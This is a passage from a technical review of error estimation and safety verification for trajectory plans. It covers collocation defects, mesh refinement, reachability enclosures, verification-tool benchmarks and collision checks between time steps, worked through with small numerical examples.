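The defects also show where to refine the mesh. Kelly's basic scheme leaves accurate segments unchanged and divides the others into two, three or four parts, depending on the largest error in each. A more elaborate scheme divides a segment if the error within it has a spike and otherwise raises the degree of the polynomial.

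Most refinement schemes use the local defect, the violation of the limits or both, according to *Reliable Solution to Dynamic Optimization Problems using Integrated Residual Regularized Direct Collocation* (2025). The paper's method includes the integrated defect in the optimisation, which can give a more accurate plan than ordinary collocation on the same mesh.

### Position and speed that disagree

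The block's error comes from a weakness in the usual collocation formulas. Robots and vehicles obey laws about acceleration, which engineers rewrite as equations for position and speed. In *Collocation Methods for Second Order Systems* (2022), Moreno-Martín, Ros and Celaya showed that this rewriting is harmless until the planner discretises the problem. The formulas then represent position and speed by polynomials of the same degree, although speed is the derivative of position and should have a lower degree. As a result, the speed polynomial matches the derivative of the position polynomial at the collocation points but diverges from it between them.

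As a result, the position curve can violate the law of motion even at the collocation points. In the block's first segment, the force falls from 6 N to 3 N, so the acceleration should fall from 6 to 3 m/s². The position curve has a constant acceleration of 4.5 m/s², which is wrong at both ends. A feedback controller cannot follow both the planned position and the planned speed, because no real motion has both.

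The correction is to raise the degree of the position curve by one and define speed as its derivative. With acceleration a and step h, the corrected trapezoidal formulas are

speed(k+1) = speed(k) + (h/2) · (a(k) + a(k+1))

position(k+1) = position(k) + h · speed(k) + (h²/6) · (2a(k) + a(k+1))

The speed formula is unchanged. For the block with the same force, the new position formula gives exactly 1 m.

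Moreno-Martín and colleagues compared the usual and corrected formulas on a cart that swings up a pole, a walking robot with five links, and a robot arm that throws a ball at 10 m/s. They measured how far the position curve's acceleration differed from the one the equations require, integrated over the whole plan:

| Problem | Trapezoidal, usual | Trapezoidal, corrected | Hermite–Simpson, usual | Hermite–Simpson, corrected |
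|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position (m/s) | 0.504 | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.016 |
| Pole angle (rad/s) | 1.281 | 0.170 | 0.338 | 0.052 |
| Walking robot (rad/s) | 0.5328 | 0.0081 | 0.0182 | 0.0011 |
| Throwing arm (rad/s) | 6.12 | 1.06 | 1.24 | 0.43 |

The gain ranges from about threefold for the arm with Hermite–Simpson to about 66-fold for the walking robot with the trapezoidal formulas. Computing times hardly changed. For the arm, the computation took 6.4 s with the usual trapezoidal formulas and 6.1 s with the corrected ones.

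The measure is somewhat biased towards the corrected formulas because they force this particular error to zero at every collocation point. A 66-fold reduction in the error does not mean that a replay will end 66 times closer to the plan. But the correction adds almost no computation and removes a real inconsistency, so it makes sense to use it for any vehicle whose equations determine acceleration.

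### Simulating each interval forwards and backwards

Instead of integrating the defect, Haman and Rao (2024), in *Adaptive Mesh Refinement and Error Estimation Method for Optimal Control*, estimate the error with short simulations. After the optimiser has solved the problem on one mesh, their method treats each mesh interval separately:

1. Draw a polynomial through the planned inputs in the interval.
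2. Start from the planned state at the beginning of the interval and simulate forwards to its end.
3. Start from the planned state at the end and simulate backwards to the beginning.
4. At each point of both simulations, take the difference from the planned state polynomial.
5. Divide each difference by 1 plus the largest absolute value of that state variable anywhere in the plan.
6. Take the largest result, over both directions and all state variables, as the error of the interval.

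After the braking car's first second, the speed-first plan puts it at 15 m, while a forward simulation puts it at 17.5 m. The relative error is this 2.5 m difference divided by one plus the largest distance in the plan, which is 30 m, giving 2.5/31, or about 0.08. The scaling matters when an engineer compares the error with a safety margin, because a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ means about a millimetre for a position that reaches 1,000 m, but about a metre for one that reaches 1,000 km.

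If the error e of an interval exceeds the tolerance, the method first adds collocation points, which raises the degree of the polynomial. The number of new points is log₁₀(e/tolerance), rounded up. For an error of 3 × 10⁻³ and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the method adds four points. If the new total would exceed a maximum set by the user, the method divides the interval into equal parts instead. With a minimum of 3 points and a maximum of 10, an interval that needs 12 points becomes four intervals of 3 points each.

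The method also coarsens the mesh where it is finer than necessary. When two neighbouring intervals both meet the tolerance, it extends the forward simulation from the first into the second, using the first interval's input polynomial, and does the same backwards. If the error stays within the tolerance, it merges the two intervals. Otherwise it tries to remove collocation points. The optimiser then solves the problem again on the new mesh, and the cycle repeats until every interval meets the tolerance.

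### Results on three test problems

Haman and Rao tested the method on a supersonic aircraft climbing as fast as possible, a robot arm turning in the shortest time, and a "hyper-sensitive" mathematical problem with rapid changes at both ends and almost none in between. Every run started from 30 points in 10 intervals and used a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table compares the results for a minimum of three collocation points per interval with those of the earlier method that reached the smallest mesh with its own error estimate.

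| Problem | Method | Collocation points | Intervals | Error found by simulation | Computing time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft climb | Earlier | 103 | 16 | 1.20 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.56 |
| Aircraft climb | Haman and Rao | 77 | 12 | 0.94 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.08 |
| Robot arm | Earlier | 81 | 19 | 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.40 |
| Robot arm | Haman and Rao | 47 | 9 | 0.66 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 |
| Hyper-sensitive | Earlier | 101 | 25 | 0.90 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.22 |
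| Hyper-sensitive | Haman and Rao | 91 | 21 | 0.83 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.77 |

The new method produces smaller final meshes but usually needs more rounds of optimisation and more time. With a minimum of two points per interval, it halved the mesh for the robot arm from 84 points to 42 but took eleven times as long. For someone who has to validate a plan, the error matters more than the mesh size, and a defect-based estimate of the error can be too low or too high. For the robot arm, the earlier method's defect-based estimate was 0.35 × 10⁻⁶, well within the tolerance, but simulation found an error more than six times as large. On the coarse starting mesh of the hyper-sensitive problem, the defect-based estimate was 96 and simulation found 0.42.

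Haman and Rao set the simulation tolerance to 10⁻⁶, the same as the mesh tolerance, so the simulation's own error could be as large as the error it was supposed to measure. They repeated the runs with a more accurate integrator, and the result for the aircraft changed by less than 1%, which is reassuring. A tighter tolerance would still be a better default.

The backward simulation failed on the hyper-sensitive problem. Without control, the problem's equation is x′ = −x³, whose solutions decay towards zero in forward time. The backward solution starts from the required final value of 1 and becomes infinite after half a time unit, but the plan lasts 10,000 units. Haman and Rao therefore used only the forward half of the estimate for this problem. This worked, but an automatic version would have to detect such failures.

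### Whether a final replay is still necessary

Every simulation starts from a planned state, so the plan and the simulations agree only within each interval. This agreement therefore does not support Haman and Rao's argument that a separate replay after the last refinement is unnecessary.

How much the errors accumulate over a plan depends on the vehicle. If errors do not grow, twelve intervals with an error of 10⁻⁶ each add up to roughly 10⁻⁵ at most, and a full replay would show nothing new. In Leek and Eriksson's unstable system, with 100 intervals of one time unit and states that started at 1, the same error per interval could add up to about 0.2 by the end of the plan, even though every interval would pass the test. One of Sharma and colleagues' rocket plans failed its full replay in this way.

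A full replay can also test the inputs more realistically. Haman and Rao's simulations use the polynomial through the planned inputs, which may overshoot near an abrupt switch and exceed the engine's maximum thrust. The simulations could still match the plan perfectly, because both would include the impossible thrust. A replay that caps the input at the engine's limit would reveal the discrepancy.

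The replay takes little computation compared with several rounds of optimisation, so there is little reason to leave it out. The interval simulations are still useful for an unstable vehicle, because an open-loop replay may diverge even if the plan is sound. For such a vehicle, the full replay should run closed loop.

In a later application, *Optimal Multi-Mode Propulsion Mission Design Using Direct Collocation* (2025), Haman and Rao planned spacecraft transfers between two orbits near the Moon. They kept the mesh tolerance of 10⁻⁶ but tightened the simulation tolerance to 10⁻¹⁰, which removes the doubt about the earlier tests. They also added a separate method for locating jumps in the input. Once they knew the order of the engine's switches, they divided the transfer at those switches and let the optimiser adjust the switch times. They again describe the simulations during refinement as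 verification of the plan. Many orbits of this kind are unstable, so a replay of the whole transfer would be a stronger test.

### Other recent approaches

Refining the mesh changes the number of unknowns, and so the size of the problem the optimiser has to solve. *MPC for nonlinear systems* (2026), a review of discretisation methods for controllers that continually replan, calls this the major disadvantage of collocation. *Incorporating the nonlinearity index into adaptive-mesh sequential convex optimization* (2025) keeps the number of segments fixed and lets the optimiser change their lengths. The optimiser chooses lengths that improve the objective, such as fuel use, and these need not give the smallest error. A plan made this way still needs an independent error estimate, for the same reason as in Harzer and colleagues' example.

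In *A Posteriori Second-Order Guarantees for Bolza Problems via Collocation*, Zheng and Mei (2026) address the harder question of how far the plan is from an exact optimal solution, whose inputs may differ as well as its states. From a finished collocation plan, they construct continuous curves and combine the violations of the equations of motion, the boundary conditions and the optimality conditions into one number, E. If E is small enough and certain regularity conditions hold, an exact solution lies within a distance proportional to E. If E is also small compared with how steeply the cost rises around the plan, that solution is a local optimum. If the test fails, they refine the mesh or raise the polynomial degree and repeat the test.

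The constant that converts E into a distance can grow exponentially with the plan's duration, so a long plan may need an extremely small E to pass. The main theory also omits limits on the state and input during the plan. Zheng and Mei outline an extension to such limits but leave the details to future work, so the test cannot yet certify a typical vehicle plan, which must avoid obstacles and stay within braking limits.

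## Proving an upper bound on the error

An error estimate is a judgement of how large the error probably is, while a guarantee is an upper bound on the error that holds as long as the assumptions of its proof do. The difference matters when an estimate fails, as extrapolation did for Leek and Eriksson's unstable system.

A proven bound usually takes more work and computing time than an estimate, and it is larger than the real error, so it leads engineers to reject some good plans. It is worthwhile when a plan runs close to a safety limit and a failure would be very expensive, or when nobody will look at the result before the vehicle moves. If the estimated error is 1 cm and the safety margin is 1 m, a proof adds little. A bound on the discretisation error does not cover model error unless the engineer includes the unknown effects as disturbances.

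### The classical bound for Euler's method

For the braking car, the explicit Euler method is the position-first rule. The classical bound on its error depends on the time step and three other numbers:

- L, the Lipschitz constant, limits how strongly the rate of change depends on the state: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for any two states x and y under the same input.
- M is the largest size of x″, the rate at which x′ itself changes, along the exact solution.
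- T is the duration of the plan.

Let E(k) be the distance between the computed and exact states after k steps. A single Euler step from the exact state misses the next exact state by at most M·Δt²/2. The step also stretches the error that is already there, by a factor of at most 1 + L·Δt. Together these give

E(k+1) ≤ (1 + L·Δt) · E(k) + M·Δt²/2

The error starts at zero. Applying the inequality N = T/Δt times produces a geometric series, which adds up to

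E(N) ≤ (M·Δt/2L) · ((1 + L·Δt)^N − 1)

Since 1 + L·Δt is never larger than e^(L·Δt), it follows that

error ≤ (M·Δt/2L) · (e^(LT) − 1)

The corresponding result for continuous time is Grönwall's inequality.

For the braking car, a speed difference of 1 m/s changes the rate of travel by 1 m/s, so L = 1. The only nonzero second derivative is s″ = −5, so M = 5. With T = 4 and Δt = 1, the bound is 2.5 × (e⁴ − 1), or about 134 m, while the actual error is 10 m.

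The bound is correct but almost useless here. To guarantee an error below 1 m, the planner would need a step of about 0.0075 s, although the actual error is already below 1 m with a step of 0.1 s. The exponential term makes the bound much larger for longer plans. With the same L and M, it would be about 55 km for a ten-second manoeuvre.

The derivation assumes that every error keeps growing at the rate L, whatever its direction. For the braking car, Euler's method makes no error in speed, and an error in position stays the same size, so the four errors of 2.5 m just add up to 10 m.

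### Tighter growth rates

The logarithmic norm is a more accurate measure of how fast errors grow. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories*, define it for a matrix A as

μ(A) = limit of (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h shrinks to zero from above

Here I is the identity matrix, and A contains the partial derivatives of f with respect to the state. If μ(A) is at most c everywhere in a region, the distance between two exact solutions in that region grows by a factor of at most e^(ct) in time t.

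Unlike the Lipschitz constant L, the logarithmic norm μ can be negative, and when it is, solutions approach each other. For the stiff equation x′ = −300(x − cos t), L is 300 and μ is −300. The classical bound for one second contains the factor e³⁰⁰, about 10¹³⁰, although the actual errors decay almost immediately.

With ordinary straight-line distance, μ is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, which is 1/2 for the braking car. Using 1/2 instead of L as the growth rate for each step's error of 2.5 m gives a bound of 32 m.

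The remaining slack comes from adding metres to metres per second with equal weight. An engineer may instead count speed differences ten times as much, which lowers L to 0.1 and leaves M at 5 because the speed has no second derivative.

| Bound for the braking car, Δt = 1 s | Metres |
|---|---|
| Classical bound | 134 |
| Same bound before the exponential replaces (1 + L·Δt)^N | 37.5 |
| Logarithmic norm in place of L | 32 |
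| Classical bound, speed weighted 10 times | 12.3 |
| Classical bound, speed weighted 100 times | 10.2 |
| Actual error | 10 |

For an unstable system, part of the bound's growth reflects real growth in the error. In Leek and Eriksson's example, L is about 1.02, so over 100 time units the classical bound contains a factor of about 10⁴⁴. Replacing L with the ordinary logarithmic norm, 0.48, reduces the factor to about 10²¹. The best weighting lowers the rate to 0.1 and the factor to 22,000. No weighting can give a smaller factor, because the system amplifies disturbances by that much.

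An engineer who already has a plan can also replace the worst case M with the plan's own defects. If the planned curve starts at the right state and has the defect ε(s) at time s, its error at time t is at most

∫ e^(μ(t − s)) · |ε(s)| ds, from 0 to t

For the braking car, we can connect the planned positions with straight lines, and likewise the planned speeds. The position defect then rises from 0 to 5 m/s over each one-second step, contributing 2.5 m. Weighting speed heavily makes μ close to zero, so the bound is again about 10 m.

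Harapanahalli and Coogan also use the known trajectory to tighten μ. The usual method has to cover every pair of solutions in a region, while theirs only compares each solution with the known trajectory. It changes the state variables one at a time, so some of the partial derivatives need bounds only at the known values. They tested it on a robot arm over ten seconds. For the largest set of starting states, the usual method failed and theirs still produced a bound. The theorem assumes that the bounding equations are solved exactly, but their program uses Euler's method with a step of 0.001 s, so a strict guarantee would also have to include the numerical error.

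### Enclosing every solution

Validated integration computes sets that contain the exact solution at every moment. It can start from a range of states and allow for disturbances, in which case the sets enclose every state the system can reach. It rounds every bound outwards so that errors in the computer's arithmetic cannot invalidate the result.

The simplest sets are intervals. During the braking car's first second, its speed is between 15 and 20 m/s, so it travels between 15 and 20 m. In the next three seconds it travels 10–15, 5–10 and 0–5 m. The stopping distance is therefore between 30 and 50 m, and these two bounds are the two planners' predictions. Halving the time step halves the width of the interval.

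In most systems the rate of change depends on the state, so a program needs to know where the solution goes before it can bound the rate. It gets around this by guessing a set and then checking the guess. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, give an example with x′ = x², a start z anywhere between 1 and 1.25, and a step of 1/8:

1. Guess that the solution is z + z²t, plus or minus 0.125. A polynomial with an error interval like this is a Taylor model.
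2. Bound x² for every curve that fits the guess.
3. Integrate those bounds from the start z to get a new set of curves.
4. Compare the new set with the guess. Its deviation from z + z²t is between −0.047 and 0.082, which is inside ±0.125.

Because every curve in the guessed set leads to another curve in the same set, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution is in that set. The largest true deviation in this example is about 0.036. If the check fails, the program can widen the error interval or shorten the step and try again.

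### How enclosures grow

Enclosures grow even when the solutions do not spread out. Suppose a square box encloses the possible states of a system that simply rotates, such as an undamped oscillation. After an eighth of a turn, the square stands on its corner, and the upright box around it is √2 times as wide. Repeating this for a full turn of eight steps makes the box 16 times as wide. Smaller steps make the growth worse, and the factor per turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535. This is called the wrapping effect, and it can be avoided by using an enclosure with a better shape.

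A zonotope is a shape made by adding line segments together, such as a parallelogram. A rotated zonotope is still a zonotope, so rotation adds no error. But new errors add segments at each step, and the program occasionally has to merge some of them, which enlarges the set. A Taylor model tracks how the final state depends on the starting state, so wrapping enlarges only its error interval. *TERA* (2026), an open-source tool based on Taylor models, uses a method called shrink-wrapping to limit that growth over long periods.

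Another method simulates one trajectory and surrounds it with a ball or ellipsoid. *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025) uses an optimiser to vary the shape along the trajectory so that the final set is small. Any choice of shape gives a valid enclosure, so the user can stop the optimiser at any time.

The choice of tool can greatly affect the computed range. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) compares five verification tools on shared problems. When the starting range in a seven-variable model of enzyme activity was widened tenfold, the final range of one variable grew about tenfold with JuliaReach, 15-fold with CORA and 200-fold with DynIbex.

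### The acceptance test

A plan passes if g(x) ≤ 0 for every state x in the enclosure, at every moment of the plan. If part of the enclosure crosses the limit, the plan fails the test but may still be safe, because the part beyond the limit may contain no real solution. The enclosure proves a violation only if all of it lies beyond the limit at some moment.

The braking car shows all three outcomes:

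| Time step (s) | Enclosure of the stopping distance (m) | Obstacle at 35 m | Obstacle at 45 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 to 50 | undecided | undecided |
| 0.5 | 35 to 45 | undecided | safe, with nothing to spare |
| 0.4 | 36 to 44 | collision proved | safe |

If the result is undecided, it makes sense to tighten the enclosure first by taking a smaller step, using a better shape or splitting the starting range into parts. If the result is still undecided, the engineer can treat the plan as unproven and change it. The engineer can also search the starting range for a simulated trajectory that clearly violates the limit. Finding one would show that the plan fails.

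### A car benchmark

In one of Geretti and colleagues' problems, a car on a road follows a planned trajectory under feedback control. The car has five state variables: steering angle, heading, speed and two coordinates. The planned state adds five more variables. The tools had to prove that, despite measurement errors and disturbances of up to 0.3 m/s² in acceleration, the control inputs stay within their limits and the car hits no obstacle or road edge.

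CORA, a MATLAB toolbox, proved this in 150 seconds using zonotopes and a step of 0.005 s. DynIbex took 357 seconds. JuliaReach took 168 seconds, but it does not support disturbances that vary over time. It treated each disturbance as an unknown constant, so its result covers fewer situations than the benchmark describes. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, took 27 seconds but proved only the input limits. Ariadne did not yet support the required input format.

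These times are acceptable for checking a finished plan before deployment, but far too long for a robot that makes a new plan every half second.

### Errors in the verification tools

A guarantee also depends on the program that computes it. Qian and Platzer built a checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and ran it on 17 enclosures from three tools. It certified all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach.

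A rejection means that the tool's record does not justify the enclosure, which may still be correct. But the rejections led Qian and Platzer to real errors on other problems. For x′ = x² with x(0) = 1, the solver that JuliaReach uses gave an upper bound on x at t = 1/8 that was 0.0000018 below the true value of 8/7. For the same equation with x(0) anywhere between 7/8 and 9/8, Flow* reported that x stayed within a safety limit, although an exact solution violated it.

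For a car, an extra millimetre of margin would cover errors this small, but the same mistakes might produce larger errors elsewhere. Checking the eight good enclosures took between 16 seconds and half an hour. The checker could not handle the car benchmark as it stands, because it accepts only polynomial equations and the car model contains sines, cosines and tangents.

### Events and mode switches

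The Euler bound requires a finite Lipschitz constant L, but none exists across a mode switch, such as a car changing from coasting to braking, because the dynamics f jump there. If the switch happens at a planned time, we can put a time point there, bound the error on each part separately, and carry the error from one part into the next.

If the state triggers the switch, an error in the state also changes the time of the switch. Suppose an automatic brake engages when the car reaches a certain point, and the enclosure is 2 m long as it arrives at 20 m/s. The car could then start braking at any time within a 0.1 s interval, so its possible speeds differ by up to 0.5 m/s. If the enclosure arrived at 1 m/s, the interval would be 2 s.

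The worst case is a trajectory that barely touches the trigger. Some solutions then switch and others never do, so the tool must follow both groups. Every further undecided event can double the number of sets. Geretti and colleagues included such a case, a predator–prey model whose path almost touches a circular boundary. With a starting range of only ±0.012, some solutions cross the boundary twice and others four times.

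Another test modelled a spacecraft that approaches a space station and may abort at any moment between 120 and 150 minutes. Ariadne did not finish, because it produced a huge number of separate sets and had no way to recombine them. CORA and JuliaReach, which enclose many sets in a single set when the spacecraft switches modes, finished in 35 and 110 seconds. Combining sets saves time but makes the enclosure larger.

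### Checking collision avoidance in discrete time

A vehicle that reacts to moving obstacles has no single plan to enclose in an error bound. In *Model Checking Collision Avoidance of Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicles*, Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues therefore replace the vehicle's nonlinear motion with a simpler model that allows more possible positions. An algorithm can decide the safety questions about their discrete-time model, which is not always possible for the original motion.

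The paper simplifies the motion in two stages. First, it replaces the real trajectory with straight reference lines surrounded by a safe zone of radius r. This requires a Lyapunov function for the tracking error, which proves that the controller keeps the error bounded. The paper takes r from an earlier method by Fan and colleagues and does not calculate it. Second, it samples the positions of the vehicle and the obstacles at regular intervals of at most r/V, where V is the obstacles' maximum speed. For a radius of 1 m and obstacles moving at up to 5 m/s, the interval is at most 0.2 s.

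A longer version, *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicle Models*, also uses the tracking-error bound to choose the map's cell size. Cells that are too large block usable paths, and cells that are too small waste computing time.

The proof of the second stage has a gap. It assumes that an obstacle farther than r from the vehicle's line at two successive samples can come within r between those samples only by crossing the line. This is false near the end of the line. Suppose r is 1 m and an obstacle passes 0.99 m beyond the end, moving 0.4 m between samples. It is 1.01 m away at both samples but 0.99 m away halfway between them. Requiring a distance of r + V·Δt/2 at the samples would close the gap, because the obstacle is never more than V·Δt/2 from its nearest sampled position.

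A pass in the discrete model is meant to prove that the real vehicle is safe, but a fail may be a false alarm, because the reference line can come within r of an obstacle that the vehicle avoids. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this after their first theorem, although they say in their introduction that the method loses no completeness.

The method was used to test an algorithm that steers a vehicle around obstacles with simulated force fields. The model checker Uppaal Stratego explored every state the discrete model could reach. The original algorithm failed in every scenario. In one failure, the forces pulled the vehicle towards the obstacle. In another, an obstacle approached head-on and the vehicle kept backing away until it reached the edge of the map, where the obstacle hit it.

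With both faults corrected, the algorithm passed every scenario with one obstacle. The collision check covered about 548,000 states in 2.7 seconds when the obstacle had one possible speed, and 12.3 million states in a minute when it had three. With two obstacles, the checker found another collision within eight seconds.

The passes apply only to the obstacle behaviour in the model, where obstacles could not appear too close to avoid and kept their direction for several sampling periods. Finding these faults before anyone drove the vehicle is still useful, and the gap in the proof does not affect that result.

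### A guarantee for the planned inputs

The bounds so far concern the states that follow from given inputs. In *QuITO v.2*, Ganguly, D'Silva and Chatterjee (2024) instead bound the difference between the inputs an optimiser produces and the best possible inputs. Their bound is uniform, so it holds at every moment, not just on average.

QuITO v.2 represents the input as a sum of overlapping bell curves centred on the time points. For any tolerance, the theorem guarantees that some combination of time step, curve width and number of overlapping curves keeps the computed input within that tolerance of the optimal one. The main assumptions are:

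- The input enters the equations of motion linearly, and each input has fixed upper and lower limits.
- The cost is strongly convex, which rules out many problems with several competing solutions.
- The functions in the problem are smooth, and the constraints meet certain regularity conditions.
- The time points are evenly spaced.

These assumptions, together with some technical conditions, ensure that the optimal input has a limited slope. The theorem therefore does not cover plans that switch abruptly between full throttle and full brake. QuITO v.2 can detect such switches and add time points around them, but without the same guarantee.

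Ganguly and colleagues applied the theorem to the Aly–Chan problem, whose optimal input is −sin t. For a tolerance of 0.01, the slope of this input allows a time step of about 0.005. The second condition on the step contains a constant K₀, which relates the error at the time points to the step size. They found K₀ by solving the problem once and comparing the result with the known optimum. The error was 0.0083, so K₀ was about 1.5. They report that this reduces the permitted step to 0.0038, but their formula gives 0.00037, about a tenth of that.

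The slip does no harm in this example because the computed input had already met the tolerance with the first step. The larger difficulty is that engineers don't know the optimal input for a new problem, so they can't measure K₀ or the slope this way. The theorem proves that a suitable step exists, but they would still have to estimate it or derive the constants separately.

A small error in the input can also become a larger error in the state. In the paper's second example, the Bryson–Denham problem, the input is an acceleration and the position must not exceed 1/9. The optimal trajectory stays at this limit from t = 1/3 to t = 2/3. An input error of 0.05, the paper's chosen tolerance, could shift the position by 0.05·t²/2, which is 0.011 at t = 2/3, or a tenth of the limit. A plan could therefore satisfy the guarantee and still violate the safety limit, so its states need a separate check.

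## Checking safety limits between time steps

A trajectory can be exactly right at every time point and still break a safety limit between two of them. Suppose a plan drives a 4.5 m car along a straight road at a steady 20 m/s, and an obstacle occupies the road from 101 m to 103 m. The planner checks for collisions every 0.5 s, or every 10 m. At one check, the car's front is at 100 m, 1 m short of the obstacle. At the next, the front is at 110 m and the rear is at 105.5 m, 2.5 m beyond the obstacle. Both checks pass, although the plan drives the car through the obstacle between them.

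The car overlaps the obstacle while it travels 4.5 + 2 = 6.5 m, which takes 0.325 s. This is shorter than the interval between checks, so the whole overlap can fall between two checks. If the obstacle's position is random, the planner misses the collision 35% of the time.

This also happens with real planning software. *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) tested paths from RRT-Connect, a widely used planner that grows random trees of possible motions from the start and the goal. The paths passed the planner's own checks at separate points, but many of them failed when the test also covered the motion between those points.

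Most trajectory optimisers do not fully enforce limits between time steps. Hayner and colleagues compare 22 tools and credit only two with enforcing them in continuous time: their own OpenSCvx and SCvxGEN, which is not yet public. This count is a little strict, because two of the other tools have partial remedies, according to *FACTO* (2026), which presents an optimiser for robot arms. GPMP2 inserts extra states between the planned ones, and TrajOpt checks the space that the robot sweeps through.

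There are four main remedies:

| Remedy | Method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Denser checks | Check so often that the vehicle cannot get far between checks | Many more constraints if the optimiser has to enforce them |
| Swept volumes | Check the whole region that the vehicle passes through | Difficult geometry when the vehicle turns |
| Locating the crossing | Find the moment at which the vehicle reaches the limit | Can miss a violation that begins and ends between two samples |
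| Limits inside the optimisation | Add up the violation over each interval and restrict the total | A small violation may remain |

### How far the vehicle can move between checks

If the checks are Δt apart and include the start and end of the plan, every moment is within Δt/2 of a check. A vehicle whose speed is at most v can shorten its distance to a fixed obstacle by at most v per second. Between checks, the gap can therefore shrink unseen by at most

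v · Δt / 2

For the car, this is 20 × 0.5 / 2 = 5 m. A plan with at least 5 m of clearance at every check is also safe between checks. The plan above, with gaps of 1 m and 2.5 m, fails this test. If the engineer can allow only 0.5 m of margin for movement between checks, the time step must be at most 2 × 0.5 / 20 = 0.05 s. Other errors require additional margin.

The speed v must include every motion that can close the gap. If another car approaches at 20 m/s, v is 40 m/s and the allowance doubles. If the car turns, v must also account for its corners moving faster than its centre.

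A less cautious test uses the gaps at two neighbouring checks. To hit the obstacle and get clear again between the checks, the car would have to close the first gap and then open the second. It does not have time to do both if the two gaps add up to more than v·Δt. With a step of 0.5 s, gaps of 8 m and 3 m pass this test, although the simpler rule would reject the 3 m gap.

Checking a finished plan at shorter intervals takes very little computation. A ten-second replay checked every 0.05 s needs 201 distance calculations. The checks do not have to match the planner's time points, because the replay provides the state at any moment.

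Adding time points takes much more computation inside an optimiser, because each one adds unknowns as well as limits. Yuan and Yu (2025), in *Sequential Convex Programming with Filtering-Based Warm-Starting*, point out that the problem is worse for several drones in a shared space, because each pair has to keep its distance. Eight drones form 28 pairs, so going from 20 time points to 200 would raise the number of distance limits from 560 to 5,600.

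### Errors that shrink with the step or with its square

The speed rule is too cautious for a car that drives alongside a wall, because most of its speed is parallel to the wall. An acceleration bound is more useful here. If a limit g(x) ≤ 0 holds at two successive checks and its second derivative is never larger than A in size, then between them g is at most

A · Δt² / 8

Suppose the car's acceleration towards or away from a straight wall is at most 4 m/s². With a step of 0.5 s, its centre can cross the limit by at most 4 × 0.25 / 8 = 0.125 m, compared with 5 m under the speed rule. Halving the step divides this allowance by four. The formula requires g to change smoothly, so it does not apply to the distance between the first car and its obstacle, which shrinks at 20 m/s and then abruptly starts to grow.

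Limits on forces need more care, because the planned input can jump at a time point. Pham and Pham (2017), in *A New Approach to Time-Optimal Path Parameterization based on Reachability Analysis*, analyse this for a robot that has to follow a fixed path as fast as possible. Their planner divides the path into segments of length Δ and uses a constant acceleration u in each. The squared speed, x, then changes by 2Δu over a segment. They compare two ways of enforcing the limits:

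- The collocation scheme checks the acceleration only at the start of its segment. The largest violation is O(Δ), which means that it shrinks in proportion to Δ.
- The first-order interpolation scheme checks the same acceleration at both ends of the segment. The largest violation is O(Δ²), so halving the segments divides it by about four.

Suppose a car's engine can provide 3 m/s² of acceleration, and drag uses up 0.01·x of it, where x is the squared speed. At 10 m/s, x is 100 and drag takes 1 m/s², so the collocation scheme allows an acceleration u of 2 m/s². By the end of a 5 m segment, x has risen to 120, and the engine has to provide 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 m/s², which exceeds its limit by 0.2 m/s². The next check does not detect this because the planner has already switched to a lower acceleration for the next segment. Halving the segment length to 2.5 m halves the excess to 0.1 m/s².

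Checking both ends of the 5 m segment limits the acceleration to about 1.82 m/s². This eliminates the violation because the required force changes linearly with distance here. On a curved path, the force usually changes nonlinearly, so the O(Δ²) error remains.

Checking both ends of each segment needs about twice as many inequalities. The computing time of Pham and Pham's algorithm is proportional to the number of inequalities times the number of segments, so this takes about as long as doubling the number of segments. On a reasonably fine grid, checking both ends is the better use of that time.

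### Swept volumes

A swept volume is all the space an object occupies as it moves along a trajectory. *Swept Volume Computation with Enhanced Geometric Detail Preservation* (2025) gives the example of a car manoeuvring in an underground car park. In the half second between the two checks, the 4.5 m car sweeps the road from 95.5 m to 110 m. The obstacle lies within this region, so checking the swept volume reveals the collision even with the 0.5 s step.

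Exact swept volumes are hard to compute for complicated shapes. A common approximation, described in *NeuralSVCD for Efficient Swept Volume Collision Detection* (2025), divides the object into convex parts and the trajectory into short segments. For each part and segment, the program builds a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the part at both its starting and ending positions. It then tests whether any hull overlaps an obstacle.

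The hull is exact for a convex part that moves in a straight line without turning, but in a bend it misses a little of the space the part passes through. If a car 1.8 m wide takes a bend of 100 m radius at 20 m/s, the hull over half a second leaves out a strip up to 4 cm wide on the outside. An engineer can shorten the segments or enlarge the hull to cover the strip.

Computing time is the main obstacle to using swept volumes while planning. According to *Efficient Swept Volume-Based Trajectory Generation for Arbitrary-Shaped Ground Robot Navigation* (2025), an earlier method that optimised the whole path with accurate swept volumes was too slow for practical use. The paper instead proposes using the accurate calculation only in risky places, such as narrow passages, and a simpler one in open space.

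Neural networks that predict the swept volume can also save time. In the RRT-Connect experiment, an optimiser used such a network to adjust the failed paths over 50 iterations. In most settings, substantially more of them passed the continuous test afterwards. But a network can be wrong about an unfamiliar motion, so the final check should use the real geometry, as it did in that experiment.

A swept volume also doesn't record when the vehicle was at each point. If two cars cross the same junction ten seconds apart, their swept volumes overlap although the cars never collide. For moving obstacles, the program has to sweep the vehicle's motion relative to the obstacle or compare swept volumes separately for each time segment.

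### Locating the moment at which a limit is crossed

If g is negative at one check and positive at the next, the vehicle must have reached the limit in between. A program can find the moment by bisection, which means repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the change of sign. For the exact motion of the braking car, g = s − 35 is −5 m at 2 s and +2.5 m at 3 s. Ten bisections narrow this interval to about a millisecond around the crossing at 2.586 s.

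Ramirez and colleagues use changes of sign to decide how long their planner, FS+, may wait before it chooses the next action:

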